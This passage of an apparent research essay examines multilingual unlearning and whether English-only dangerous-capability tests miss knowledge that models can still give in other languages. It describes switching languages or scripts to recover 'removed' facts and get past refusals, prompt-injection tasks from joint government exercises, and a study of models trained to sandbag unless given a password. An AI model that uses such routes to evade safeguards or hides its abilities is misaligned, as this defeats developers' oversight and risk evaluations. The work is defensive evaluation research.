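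Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, give the example of an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, who won the Prix Goncourt. After they removed this fact in English, the model gave a different prize when asked in English but still gave the Prix Goncourt when asked in French.

### How unlearning works

Most of these studies use TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers first fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further, until it knows the answers. They then put a few authors in a forget set and the rest in a retain set, and train the model again. One of the simplest methods, GradDiff, minimises

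$$-\alpha_1\,\text{CE}(\text{forget}) + \alpha_2\,\text{CE}(\text{retain}),$$

where CE is the model's average error on each set and the $\alpha$s are weights. Training therefore makes the model worse on the forget set while keeping it accurate on the rest. Other methods teach the model to avoid the correct answer, or to prefer a reply such as "I don't know".

A low score on the forget set doesn't prove that the removal worked, because a badly damaged model also scores low. Researchers therefore often compare the result with a model that learned only the retain set. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, measure the access left after removal as

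$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for length. $p_{FT}$ is its value before removal, $p_U$ its value after removal, and $p_O$ its value in the model that never learned the fact. If these three values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, then $R$ is 0.5 and half the access to the fact remains.

### Removal tested in 174 languages and scripts

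In September 2026, Skow and colleagues released the widest test so far, covering 174 pairs of language and script. They used three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They taught each model the invented facts in one language, removed a tenth of them in that language, and repeated this for 27 languages. They stopped each removal once roughly 95% of the access in that language was gone. The table shows averages for three methods.

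| Method | Removed in the language used (%) | Other languages with at least 90% removed (%) | Access left in the worst language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| GradDiff | 99.7 | 71.1 | 26.2 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 18.0 | 75.4 |

After removal with RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representation of the material, a test in the language of removal would have found no remaining knowledge. But removal reached 90% in fewer than a fifth of the other languages. GradDiff did much better, though partly by removing too much. In other languages it removed 110% on average, so the model gave the correct answers less probability than a model that had never learned them would.

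The worst-language figures are less alarming than they look because each is a share of what the model had gained in that language, which was often little. Teaching raised the probability of a correct answer by 0.82 in the language used for teaching, but by only 0.09 on average when both question and answer were in another language. Picking the worst of many languages also picks out chance errors, especially where the model had learned little. The share of languages reaching 90% is less affected by these errors.

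Skow and colleagues also checked what models wrote, using models that had learned the facts in six languages. After the facts were removed in English alone, the models still gave the complete fact in 55% of their answers across the six languages.

### Facts that fail in one language and survive in another

Average scores can't show whether a model fails the same facts in each language. In May 2026, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, proposed the Knowledge Persistence Score (KPS) to measure this. For a base language $A$ and a comparison language $B$, they calculate

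$$P(\text{correct in } B \mid \text{wrong in } A)$$

over the facts in the forget set. The KPS for $A$ is the average of this over the comparison languages, and lower is better.

Researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, then removed the facts about some of them in all eight. They also tested Spanish and Afrikaans, in which the model had neither learned nor unlearned the facts. After they used a method called NPO to remove the facts about 5% of the people, the model still gave some of the facts it failed to give in English, an average of 17% in each of the other seven training languages and 5% in Spanish and Afrikaans.

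Someone testing any model only in English would want to know how many of the facts it fails to give in English it could give in another language. The 17% figure doesn't answer this, because it is an average per language. The share of facts that survived in at least one of the seven languages could be anywhere from 17% to 100%, depending on how much the surviving facts overlap between languages.

English had the lowest score of the eight base languages. In Tamil, the corresponding figures were 0.40 and 0.19. A failure in English is therefore better evidence that a fact is gone from the model than a failure in Tamil is. The model's proficiency in each language probably explains part of this, because a fact it could never give in Tamil still counts as forgotten there.

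### Near zero in English and 85% in Russian

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (June 2026), Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues separately varied the languages used to teach a model facts, remove them and ask about them. They used English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The next table shows the percentage of forget-set questions answered correctly in the cases most relevant to the concern about English tests. In these cases, Qwen2.5-7B learned the facts in a language other than English and the researchers removed them in English.

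| Taught in | English questions, before | English questions, after | Questions in the language taught, before | Questions in the language taught, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 16 | 3 | 90 | 49 |
| Turkish | 11 | 1 | 99 | 44 |
| Russian | 12 | 2 | 95 | 85 |
| Chinese | 8 | 3 | 82 | 82 |

An English test after removal would have found almost none of the knowledge in any of these models. But the model taught in Russian could still answer 85% of the questions in Russian, and the one taught in Chinese had lost nothing in Chinese.

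Removing knowledge in English caused far greater losses in the models taught in German and Turkish than in those taught in Russian and Chinese. Script seems to matter more than language family in this comparison. German and Turkish share the Latin alphabet with English, although Turkish is unrelated to it. Russian is related to English but has a different script, and the results for Russian and Chinese differ by barely more than the margin of error.

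Hindi gives a cleaner test of the effect of script because people write it in both its native script and Latin letters. Skow and colleagues removed facts using questions in romanised Hindi. In one example, the removal lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.54 to below 0.001 when the question was in romanised Hindi, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when the same question was in native script. The answer was in native script both times. This fits the script barrier that other researchers found in models' ordinary recall.

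Farashah and colleagues emphasise grammar instead. Across ten languages, similarity in sentence structure best predicted how far removal spread, with a correlation of 0.35 to 0.40. That accounts for only about 12–16% of the variation, and they compared sentence structure with measures of sound but not of script.

### Where the studies disagree

All of these researchers find that removal spreads unevenly, and that removing a fact in one language may affect a second language much more than removing it in the second affects the first. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about recent events in ten languages and scored its answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. After they used GradDiff to remove facts in Bengali, the score in English was still 0.519, but after they removed facts in English,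 the score in Bengali was only 0.009.

The studies don't entirely agree on which languages removal spreads from best. Xiang and colleagues found that it spread best from languages common in the training data, such as English. When Skow and colleagues removed facts in only one of six languages, English was the best choice in eight of nine comparisons, but removal in English still left 64–77% of access to the facts in the other five. Farashah and colleagues, however, found that removal in Russian affected English more than removal in English affected Russian.

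The studies disagree more sharply about how far removal spreads. Farashah and colleagues found that it stayed mostly within the language used. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, removing facts in one language with NPO cut the average score in the other nine from 0.77 to 0.11, lower than the 0.21 of a model that had never learned the facts. They had paired each topic to be removed with a similar one to be kept, such as Hurricane Helene with Hurricane Milton, and scores on the topics to be kept also fell in the other languages, from 0.76 to 0.39. Some of the apparent forgetting is therefore general damage. Differences in how long each group continued the removal may explain much of the disagreement, so the fixed stopping point in the 174-language benchmark is useful.

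Rewording a question without changing its language had mixed effects. In an example from Skow and colleagues, the model after removal gave the correct answer a probability of 0.83 with one English phrasing of a question and 0.62 with another. Shao and colleagues found that rewording rarely brought forgotten facts back. Same-language rewordings are therefore a useful control here too.

### Erased or only suppressed

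If removal only stops a model from expressing a fact, the fact remains in the model, where a prompt in another language could reach it. Xiang and colleagues compared models before and after removal and found that the early and middle layers had changed little, while the later layers, which turn an answer into words, had changed more. By intervening in the models' internal processing, without retraining them, they recovered about 50% of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. These are upper estimates because they tuned the intervention on the facts they were trying to recover, but the results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that removal had erased the facts.

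Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) argue in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* that unlearning can truly remove knowledge if it targets the right layer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to forget school chemistry questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Changing a layer near the output left the English chemistry score unchanged at 86%. Changing one near the input cut it to 2%, but also cut the German score on history and law from 58% to 1%. Their method, MUTE, changes a layer in between, where the model's representations of a sentence are most similar across languages. They report near-perfect removal in up to 12 languages, and the logit lens no longer showed the answers in the middle layers.

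Both groups may be right, since they used different methods. But failing to find knowledge with the logit lens is weaker evidence of erasure than failing to restore it. The chemistry questions have four options, so a model that had only lost its chemistry knowledge would score about 25% by guessing. A score of 2% suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers or had learned to avoid the right one.

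### Remedies that reach more languages

Removing the knowledge in every language is the obvious remedy, but it can also make a model produce more gibberish. In the models that had learned facts in six languages, removal in all six cut the share of answers that gave the complete fact from 55% to 14% and raised the share of gibberish from 3% to 17%. With removal in the best three languages, 20% of answers gave the complete fact and 13% were gibberish, though Skow and colleagues identified those three only after seeing the results.

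A method called COVER chooses in advance which languages to use for removing knowledge. It measures how similarly a model represents harmless text in different languages, then picks a set that together resembles the others. Compared with the average choice of three languages, COVER's choice reduced the access to removed knowledge that remained in the other languages by 8–27% for invented facts. For real news articles with human translations, the reduction was at most 6%.

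The unlearning method also matters. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, from January 2026, compares seven methods by testing statistically whether a model's answers differ from those of a model that never learned the facts. A method passes if $p > 0.1$. In Llama 3, a method called FLAT nearly passed when removal and testing were both in English ($p = 0.08$), but $p$ fell to about $10^{-12}$ when the test was in Spanish. Only UNLEARN, which identifies and removes the directions in a model's parameters that encode the facts, passed in both languages. Removing facts in several languages together improved its results in every language left out of the removal, and newer models did better than older ones.

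UNLEARN's developers ran the comparison themselves, so an independent one would be welcome. A pass means only that the test found no clear difference. Even UNLEARN failed in some cases. After knowledge was removed in English, Llama 3 passed in Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi but failed in native-script Hindi.

Lizzo and Heck (2026) conclude in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* that developers should say which ways of reaching a fact they have tested. A developer who removes weapons knowledge in English learns least from a follow-up test in English. Testing should also cover languages and scripts not used in the removal, report the worst results as well as the average, and check that related harmless knowledge has survived.

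### Models that nobody has altered

Unlearning deliberately creates a gap between languages. It proves that a model can score near zero in English and still have good access to the same knowledge in another language. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary models, where no training has suppressed the English answers.

The scores before removal in the table from Xiang and colleagues are more relevant. The model taught in Turkish answered 99% of questions in Turkish and only 11% in English before anyone tried to remove anything. Part of that gap came from trouble expressing the answer, since the score on English questions rose by 33 points when the model could reply in Turkish. (Shao and colleagues found that making a model reply in a different language lowered its scores, but their model had learned the facts in all ten languages and so had less to gain.)

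Even this setup differs from ordinary training. The model learned about a few hundred invented people from one set of questions in one language, whereas a fact normally appears in varied training documents, often in several languages. Lizzo and Heck warn that facts added by fine-tuning may not behave like those learned in the main training. The models here were also small.

Diskind and colleagues' results for an unaltered model allow a rough estimate of how often a model knows a fact that it fails to give in English. On ECLeKTic, 13 English attempts missed 25 of every 100 facts. Attempts in chosen languages must have recovered at least 9 of those 25, or about a third, though some may be lucky guesses. This share counts success in any language, so it isn't directly comparable with the 17% from the KPS. ECLeKTic covers only facts tied to one language, so the share should be lower among everything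 a model fails in English, and nobody has measured it for technical knowledge.

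## What dangerous-capability tests now do about language

After unlearning, a model can fail to recall a fact in English and still give it in Russian. Gaps like this could mislead developers about dangerous models, depending partly on which languages they test in. Capability tests are mostly in English, but tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests cover more languages, so most of the published evidence on language and safety is about refusals.

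### Anthropic's tests of Claude

Developers often publish a system card that describes a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It gives the languages of some tests but not others.

Anthropic tested the model's responses to harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model avoided helping with 94.67% of the requests without any standing instructions, and 99.53% with the instructions Anthropic uses in its chat app. Both figures combine all seven languages. If each language had the same number of requests, the model could have failed on 1% of them in six languages and 31% in the seventh, and still scored 94.67%. On the same assumption, no language could have had a failure rate much above 3% with the chat app's instructions.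 The test also left out languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Javanese, where other researchers have often found weaker refusals.

Anthropic gives less detail about the language of its capability tests. For biological and chemical weapons, specialists worked through scenarios with the model and rated how much it helped them, and Anthropic also ran automated tests. On one of these, a set of virology questions that include images, the model scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Anthropic doesn't name the language used in the specialists' exercises, the automated tests for known biological weapons, or ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn 869 known software flaws into working attacks. English is the most likely language in each case.

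The card also includes Claude's scores on general exams in other languages. Anthropic therefore measures, in several languages, how reliably Claude refuses and how much harmless knowledge it can recall. Running the virology questions in those languages too would show whether Claude's dangerous knowledge varies between them.

Anthropic already has one difficult part of such a test, a version of the model without safeguards. It took several of its biological scores from that version because refusals lowered the ordinary version's scores. Using the version without safeguards in every language would mostly rule out differences in willingness as the reason scores differ between languages, though Anthropic found that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed.

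These details date from September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models in November, and the company may have changed its tests for them. Other developers may test differently, but reliance on English seems common, since the Frontier Model Forum describes evaluations of advanced cyber and CBRN capabilities as especially concentrated in English.

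### Advice from the Frontier Model Forum

In a brief published in July 2026, the Forum warns that English tests may understate what a model can do. This warning is an inference, and the research the Forum cites on how models behave outside English is about safeguards. Most of the brief is practical advice.

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Since nobody can test all of them in depth, the Forum suggests three tiers:

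1. Full coverage for a few high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, the presence of people who pose a threat, the variety of language families and scripts, and the resources available.
2. Basic coverage for some additional languages.
3. A minimum standard of safety for low-resource languages, along with research to improve it.

Tests of whether attackers can get past safeguards should cover more languages than this, because an attacker can use any language, however few people speak it.

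The criteria for the first tier suit tests of safeguards better than tests of hidden ability. A language with many speakers has many potential attackers, but it may have few technical documents that don't also exist in English. Testers looking for hidden ability would do better to start with languages that have a large technical literature of their own, especially those written in a different script from English, since facts seem to transfer less easily between scripts. Russian and Chinese would be near the top of that list and Swahili near the bottom, though Swahili might well be more urgent for tests of safeguards.

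The Forum also warns against relying on translations of English tests, which can sound unnatural, shift in meaning and miss harms that have no English equivalent. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car" in a set of harmful requests supposedly translated by native speakers. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali checked 945 of the translations and found notable problems, or worse, in 11%. These errors explained very little of the variation in refusals. They could affect capability tests more, because one wrong technical term can make a question unanswerable.

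People who write an exam in English are likely to ask about things they have read in English. Even a perfect Russian translation of such an exam would therefore mainly measure how well a model recalls English-language knowledge in Russian. To find knowledge that the model has trouble recalling in English, somebody has to write questions from Russian sources.

The Forum says that each language needs evaluators who are both experts in the relevant science and native speakers. Few people meet both requirements. A fluent Korean speaker without training in virology may not notice that a laboratory procedure would fail, and a virologist who reads Korean slowly may miss an ambiguity in the question.

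The questions can also be dangerous, because a good test of weapons knowledge may contain details that would help someone build a weapon. Every translator, translation service or annotation platform that handles the questions could leak them. Export-control laws may restrict who can see them, so a developer might need legal advice before sending a question to a qualified reviewer in another country.

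Finally, the Forum recommends measuring uplift, which is how much further someone gets with a model than with the other resources available to them. This requires a separate baseline in each language, including what a person could find by searching the web in that language. Suppose a model recalls a technical detail only when asked in Russian. It would add little for a Russian chemist who could have found the detail with a search engine, but it might help an English-speaking chemist much more if she would never have searched in Russian.

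### Joint tests by governments

Government institutes from several countries have tested models together in many languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise led by Singapore, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants translated 699 English prompts into up to nine other languages, making over 6,000 new prompts, and gave these to Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open models that are now old.

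The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. Human annotators judged whether each response was relevant and avoided enabling harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15%.

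On privacy, the two models were less safe in English than in their best other language, giving acceptable responses about 8% and 14% less often. Only some of the prompts were available in Cantonese. On those, responses were acceptable only in English about as often as they were acceptable only in Cantonese. This could happen if the language made no difference and the models were inconsistent.

Vij and colleagues report that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages reflected real differences in content, not differences in how people graded them. Those differences could still come from inconsistency in the model, which can also write two different responses to the same English prompt. The main results come from a single run in each language, though the researchers repeated the tests in English and Japanese and judged those runs consistent enough.

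*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) next tested two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some were requests to commit fraud or reveal private information. Others were ordinary tasks in which the agent might come across a malicious instruction or accidentally reveal something sensitive. An agent passed if it refused the malicious tasks and completed the ordinary ones safely.

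The pass rate was about 40% in English and averaged about 35% across all nine languages. UK AISI's summary of the results, *International joint testing exercise*, calls safeguards in English "marginally stronger". The advantage appeared in only one of the two models. There were also few tasks, so a difference of two percentage points for one model amounts to about three tasks.

The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. An agent could fail an ordinary task by refusing it or by being unable to carry it out, and in English agents couldn't complete about 30% of them. A lower score in Telugu might therefore mean that the agent was more willing to commit fraud or that it struggled to use its tools in Telugu.

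French participants suggested an additional measure, the share of malicious tasks that an agent completes in full. To score high, an agent must be both willing and able to cause harm. Comparing this share across languages would come closer to testing dangerous ability than comparing pass rates does, though a low share could still mean that the agent refused.

The same exercise included UK-led tests of hacking ability. Two open models attempted 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from the InterCode benchmark. The researchers varied the randomness of the models' output, the number of attempts, the length limit, the prompts and the tools. They did not vary the language of the hacking tasks, although participants had translated fraud tasks into eight languages.

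Their results do show why a comparison of languages would need repeated attempts. One model solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model had mixed results on 39. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five per language might be a sensible starting point for estimating an average. Finding tasks that a model can do only occasionally would take more attempts.

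### How refusals differ from ability

A model gives dangerous help only if it is willing to answer and its answer is useful. Let $r$ be the share of dangerous requests that it refuses in some language, and $u$ the share of its remaining answers that would be seriously useful. The share of requests that get useful help is then

$$h = (1-r)\,u.$$

Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests in English and 80% in Swahili, and 60% of its English answers are useful, compared with 20% of its Swahili answers. Then $h$ is 3% in English and 4% in Swahili. An attacker does slightly better in Swahili, even though the model is much less capable in that language. Testing the model without safeguards would reveal no hidden ability in Swahili, and the developer would need to fix the refusals.

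The joint exercises on fraud, privacy and crime mostly tell us about $r$, while capability tests are meant to measure $u$. Zhang, Patel and colleagues also studied $r$, and their work is useful for understanding what affects it. They gave 315 harmful requests in ten languages to 61 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. With ten attempts at each request, this produced 1.9 million responses. They modelled the probability that a response is safe as

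$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability between 0 and 1. Here $\theta_j$ is how safely model $j$ responds in general, and $\delta_{jL}$ is how much this changes in language $L$. On the other side, $\beta_i$ is how difficult request $i$ is to handle safely in English, $\gamma_L$ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty of that particular request in that language. The factor $\alpha_i$ reflects how well the request distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

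In the paper, $\theta$ is a model's ability to respond safely. The paper calls this "ability", which is standard in the theory of testing but confusing here.

Refusals were fairly predictable. A model that refused one type of harmful request generally refused others, which suggests that it uses much the same mechanism for all of them. The researchers also used data from the other languages to predict which responses in a left-out language would be safe. Given a random safe response and a random unsafe one, their predictive model rated the safe one as more likely to be safe 87.5% of the time. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about refusals in a language it hasn't tested. The same may not be true of dangerous knowledge, since a fact may depend on a handful of documents in one language.

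The predictions work less well for some requests. Those with the largest language-specific differences tended to concern theft, property crime and weapons, while requests about discrimination showed smaller differences. English results may therefore be a worse guide to refusals about weapons than to refusals in general. In Javanese, 44% of requests had an unusually large extra difficulty, as did 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in the other seven languages.

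A model may seem safer outside English simply because it doesn't understand the question. The eight configurations of Grok that did not use reasoning responded unsafely to 35.4% of requests in English, but 18.8% in Bengali. Zhang, Patel and colleagues used another model to look for signs of incomprehension in the Grok family's responses and found them in only 2.2%. So most of Grok's safer responses were probably real refusals. The check doesn't show how useful Grok's unsafe responses would have been.

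### When a language gap could change a risk decision

Hidden knowledge would lead a developer to underestimate a risk if three conditions held together:

1. The model falls below a risk threshold in English because it can't produce some piece of knowledge.
2. It has stored that knowledge, mainly from text in another language, and can produce it in that language.
3. Someone could obtain the knowledge and use it, if need be by translating the question and the answer.

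Anthropic's decisions about Claude Mythos 5.1 show how restrictive the first condition is. One of the company's thresholds is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as having this ability and applies the corresponding safeguards, so finding that the model recalls another relevant fact in Russian wouldn't change that decision.

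Once a developer assumes that a model is dangerous, weak safeguards in other languages, such as Russian, are a bigger concern than hidden ability. Anthropic relies partly on classifiers, which are separate systems that detect and block dangerous exchanges. It did not include these classifiers in its seven-language test of harmful requests, and it doesn't name a language in its account of testing the classifiers that guard against cyberattacks.

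Anthropic's higher threshold concerns models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach this level, because the model has few original ideas, poor strategic judgment and a poor sense of how reliable its own technical claims are. It also makes errors that only an expert would catch. None of these weaknesses is a missing fact, and models usually reason at least as well in English as in other languages, so Mythos 5.1 would probably show the same weaknesses if tested in Russian.

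So hidden knowledge is most likely to affect decisions about models that are somewhat less capable than the leading ones, particularly those just below the lower threshold. Many models with published weights may be in this position, and their developers can't add safeguards after release.

How close to the threshold a model would have to be depends on how much it could recover by changing language. Suppose it scores $s$ on an English test with a threshold of $T$, and that other languages would recover a share $f$ of the points it lost. It would cross the threshold if

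$$s + f(1-s) > T.$$

Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on its two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on them. If $f$ were one third, which is roughly what Diskind and colleagues' results imply for ordinary facts with a Wikipedia article in only one language, a weaker model would cross 0.80 if its English score were above 0.70. If $f$ were only 5%, which seems more plausible for a subject with a large English literature, the model would need an English score of about 0.79.

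This calculation treats each point as separate. In a long procedure, one missing detail can make every later step impossible, so recovering a single fact might raise the score much more than expected. But a model that lacks several necessary details gains little from recovering one of them.

The third condition is easier to meet than it might seem, because a program can translate both the question and the answer. It is harder to tell which of several conflicting answers is right, especially for laboratory work.

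Search tools also affect how much recall matters. The people who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic generally had web search available. If a detail is in a Russian document online, a model may be able to find and read it without recalling it, though it would still have to try searching in Russian. Leading models read documents in other languages about as well as English ones. The most worrying knowledge is therefore in training documents that neither a person nor a search tool would easily find, and ordinary textbooks in any language are less of a concern.

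### How much relevant knowledge is missing from English

The best reason to doubt that English tests miss much dangerous knowledge is that scientists publish so much of their work in English. A model that read about a laboratory method mainly in English should recall it most easily when asked in English, and translating the question would make recall harder. Results on general academic exams fit this pattern. Zhang, Fei and colleagues found that every model they tested did better in English when a question required no local knowledge.

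To refute this argument, the Forum would need to show that some *necessary* knowledge is available only outside English, or is so rare in English that the model can't recall it. Its point that relevant knowledge also exists in other languages doesn't show this, because most facts in a Russian chemistry textbook are in English textbooks too.

Even a small share could matter if a task requires many obscure details. Suppose a task depends on 20 of them, and that each has a 2% chance of being hard to reach from English. The chance that at least one is hard to reach is

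$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

This figure is rough because it assumes the details are independent, and it probably overstates the problem. There is usually more than one way to do something, and a person who gets stuck on one method may find another in English. Details that many researchers need also tend to appear in English eventually. Still, the calculation shows why knowing that 98% of a field is in English wouldn't settle the question.

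A model may also never have stored a detail that appears in only one obscure document. This possibility is less reassuring because Calderon and colleagues found that leading models store most facts even from little-read Wikipedia pages. But Wikipedia is unusually prominent in training data, and developers can filter out documents about weapons.

The argument from English publishing is weaker for cyberattacks than for biology. A virus behaves the same way in every country, so researchers everywhere have reason to read the same papers, but software is often local. A Korean accounting program may have a manual, user forums and error messages only in Korean, and models recall that sort of local fact better in the local language. An English test built around internationally used software would not show whether a model recalls more about the Korean program when asked in Korean.

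### The missing measurement

The joint exercises and the work of Zhang, Patel and colleagues compare safeguards across languages. To find out how much English tests understate risk, researchers would have to remove a model's safeguards, give it the same number of attempts in English and in other languages, and compare how useful its dangerous knowledge is in each. The Forum's brief cites no study that does this, and describes multilingual coverage of advanced cyber and CBRN risks as limited.

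Developers may have unpublished results. The Forum notes that keeping such tests private is increasingly standard, which is reasonable because the questions can be dangerous. The lack of a public result in the Forum's brief is therefore weak evidence about what developers know. It is not evidence that tests give equal results across languages, or that models have hidden weapons knowledge accessible in Russian.

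A model that falls far short of a threshold in English for reasons such as poor judgment is unlikely to reach it in another language. But if a model falls just short because it lacks a few obscure facts, the English result alone doesn't justify releasing it without further safeguards.

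## How to test for ability that English misses

Researchers could fill most of this gap without asking a model anything dangerous. They could ask about harmless technical facts, such as the torque settings in an old tractor manual that exists only in Russian. They can publish such questions and share them with translators, which they can't safely do with questions about weapons. The answers would show whether recall of technical facts depends on language as recall of local facts does, and whether switching languages produces more correct answers than asking again in English.

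*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a similar government effort. Japan and South Korea translated hacking tasks to see whether the language changed what Mistral Large could do, and the UK gave the model ten attempts at each task. The published summary discusses lessons about method but gives no scores by language. Translated tasks are also a poor way to find knowledge that English lacks, so a better test needs questions first written in another language, called X here.

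### Writing the questions

The test needs two sets of questions. For the set sourced from language X, people who read X look for facts in harmless technical documents, such as repair guides, railway handbooks and manuals for local accounting software. A fact qualifies if a search finds it in X but not in English, the document was public well before the model's training ended, and the answer is short and hard to guess. Open questions are better than multiple choice, where correct guesses can hide failures of recall.

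The neutral set covers technical facts that are equally easy to find in both languages, such as the thread pitch of a standard bolt. It shows how much worse the model performs in language X in general. Subtracting that difference isolates knowledge access, as in *The Masked Advantage*.

Testers should write *both* sets in X and have the same people translate them into English. Suppose better access to knowledge adds $a$ to the model's performance in X relative to English, weaker proficiency subtracts $p$, and clumsy translation makes the English versions harder by $t$. The gaps between X and English are then

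$$L = a - p + t \quad\text{(X-sourced)}, \qquad G = -p + t \quad\text{(neutral)},$$

and $L - G = a$, so the translation error cancels. In *The Masked Advantage*, the two sets were translated in opposite directions, which doubled the error instead. Translation can still favour X when testers compare raw scores. To see by how much, they can translate the English versions back into X and ask those too.

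Writing new questions also reduces the chance that the model was trained on them. The Frontier Model Forum points out that most multilingual benchmarks are translations of older English ones, so a leak of the English original can contaminate every version.

Native speakers should check each translation. Zhang, Fei and colleagues paid their checkers $15 an hour, and each set took about two hours. For their largest sets, of 1,000 questions, that allows only about seven seconds per question, so careful checking of technical material will cost more. The researchers also began every cultural question with the name of the country, in both languages. Testers should do the same, because otherwise a model could guess from the Russian version of a question, but not from the English one, that the answer is Russian.

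Two extra tests help to explain failures. If the model can't complete the original passage in X when given everything up to the fact, it probably hasn't stored the fact, so the English test hasn't missed any ability. If the model fails in English even when given the whole passage, the problem is reading or translation.

### Separating the question from the thinking

The model should answer each question under several conditions, with the same number of attempts in each and a fresh conversation every time.

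| Question | Thinking | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | The usual test, repeated as a same-budget control |
| English, reworded | English | Shows what a change of wording adds |
| English, with the original name in brackets | English | Shows whether an unfamiliar spelling is the obstacle |
| English | X | Changes only the thinking language |
| X | English | Changes only the query language |
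| X | X | Changes both |

The instructions and any worked examples should be in the same language as the question. To set the thinking language, a tester can write the first few words of the model's reasoning or, if the developer doesn't allow that, ask for the language in the prompt. Either way, the tester needs to check which language the model used. The five models that Bandarkar and colleagues tested almost always thought in English, so translating the questions alone would have left the last row of the table empty.

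Length limits should be generous, since the same content takes more tokens in many languages than in English. A tight limit could cut off the attempts in X and make performance in English look better by comparison.

Testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers. A model is unlikely to refuse a question about tractors, but a filter might misclassify an unfamiliar technical term. It is also useful to count "don't know" and unintelligible answers separately. Vij and colleagues added a "not applicable" label during their joint test and recommended further labels for gibberish and mixed-language replies. A correct answer in the wrong language should count as correct. Testers can then report the score twice, once with refusals counted as wrong and once with them left out. If the languages differ only in the first score, the difference is in the model's willingness to answer.

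### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model answers 100 X-sourced questions once in English and once in X, with these results:

| | Right in X | Wrong in X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right in English** | 39 | 11 | 50 |
| **Wrong in English** | 19 | 31 | 50 |
| **Total** | 58 | 42 | 100 |

On the neutral questions, it gets 70% right in English and 60% in X. In log-odds, the gaps are

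$$L = \ln\frac{0.58}{0.42} - \ln\frac{0.50}{0.50} = 0.32, \qquad G = \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} - \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} = -0.44.$$

The knowledge-access gap is $K = 0.32 - (-0.44) = 0.76$. After allowing for the model's weaker grasp of X, asking in X roughly doubles its odds of recalling an X-sourced fact. (Zhang, Fei and colleagues estimated ability with a statistical model instead of using percentages directly, but their estimates tracked raw accuracy almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.996.)

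$K$ helps to explain the result, but it doesn't measure how much an English test would miss. To measure that, the tester needs to count questions. The model answers 69 questions in at least one language, 19 more than in English alone. It may have answered some of those 19 only because it had a second attempt. Suppose that in a second English run, the model answers 12 questions it missed in the first. The two English runs then cover 62 questions, and the excess due to language is $69 - 62 = 7$ questions.

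Even that could be chance. McNemar's test compares two sets of answers to the same questions by looking only at the questions on which they differ. If $b$ questions are right only in X and $c$ only in English, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|19-11|-1)^2}{19+11} \approx 1.6.$$

The statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the model's lead of 58 to 50 in X could still be due to chance. So could the excess of 7. If the second English run also recovered six of the 19 questions recovered in X, the comparison would be 13 against 6, and the statistic would be 1.9.

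So 100 questions are too few. If the true rates matched this example, a tester would need about 370 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 58% and 50%, and about 300 to detect the excess over a second English run. $K$ is also imprecise, with a margin of error of 0.6 to 0.8 in either direction for 100 neutral questions.

A hundred samples can be enough for other purposes. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. A model counted as hiding an ability only if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher with the password and the difference was significant on McNemar's test at 100 samples. If the password corrects ten wrong answers and changes no right answers to wrong, the test statistic is 8.1. Changing the language corrects some answers but makes others wrong, so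 a net gain of the same size is much harder to detect.

### Which language to try first

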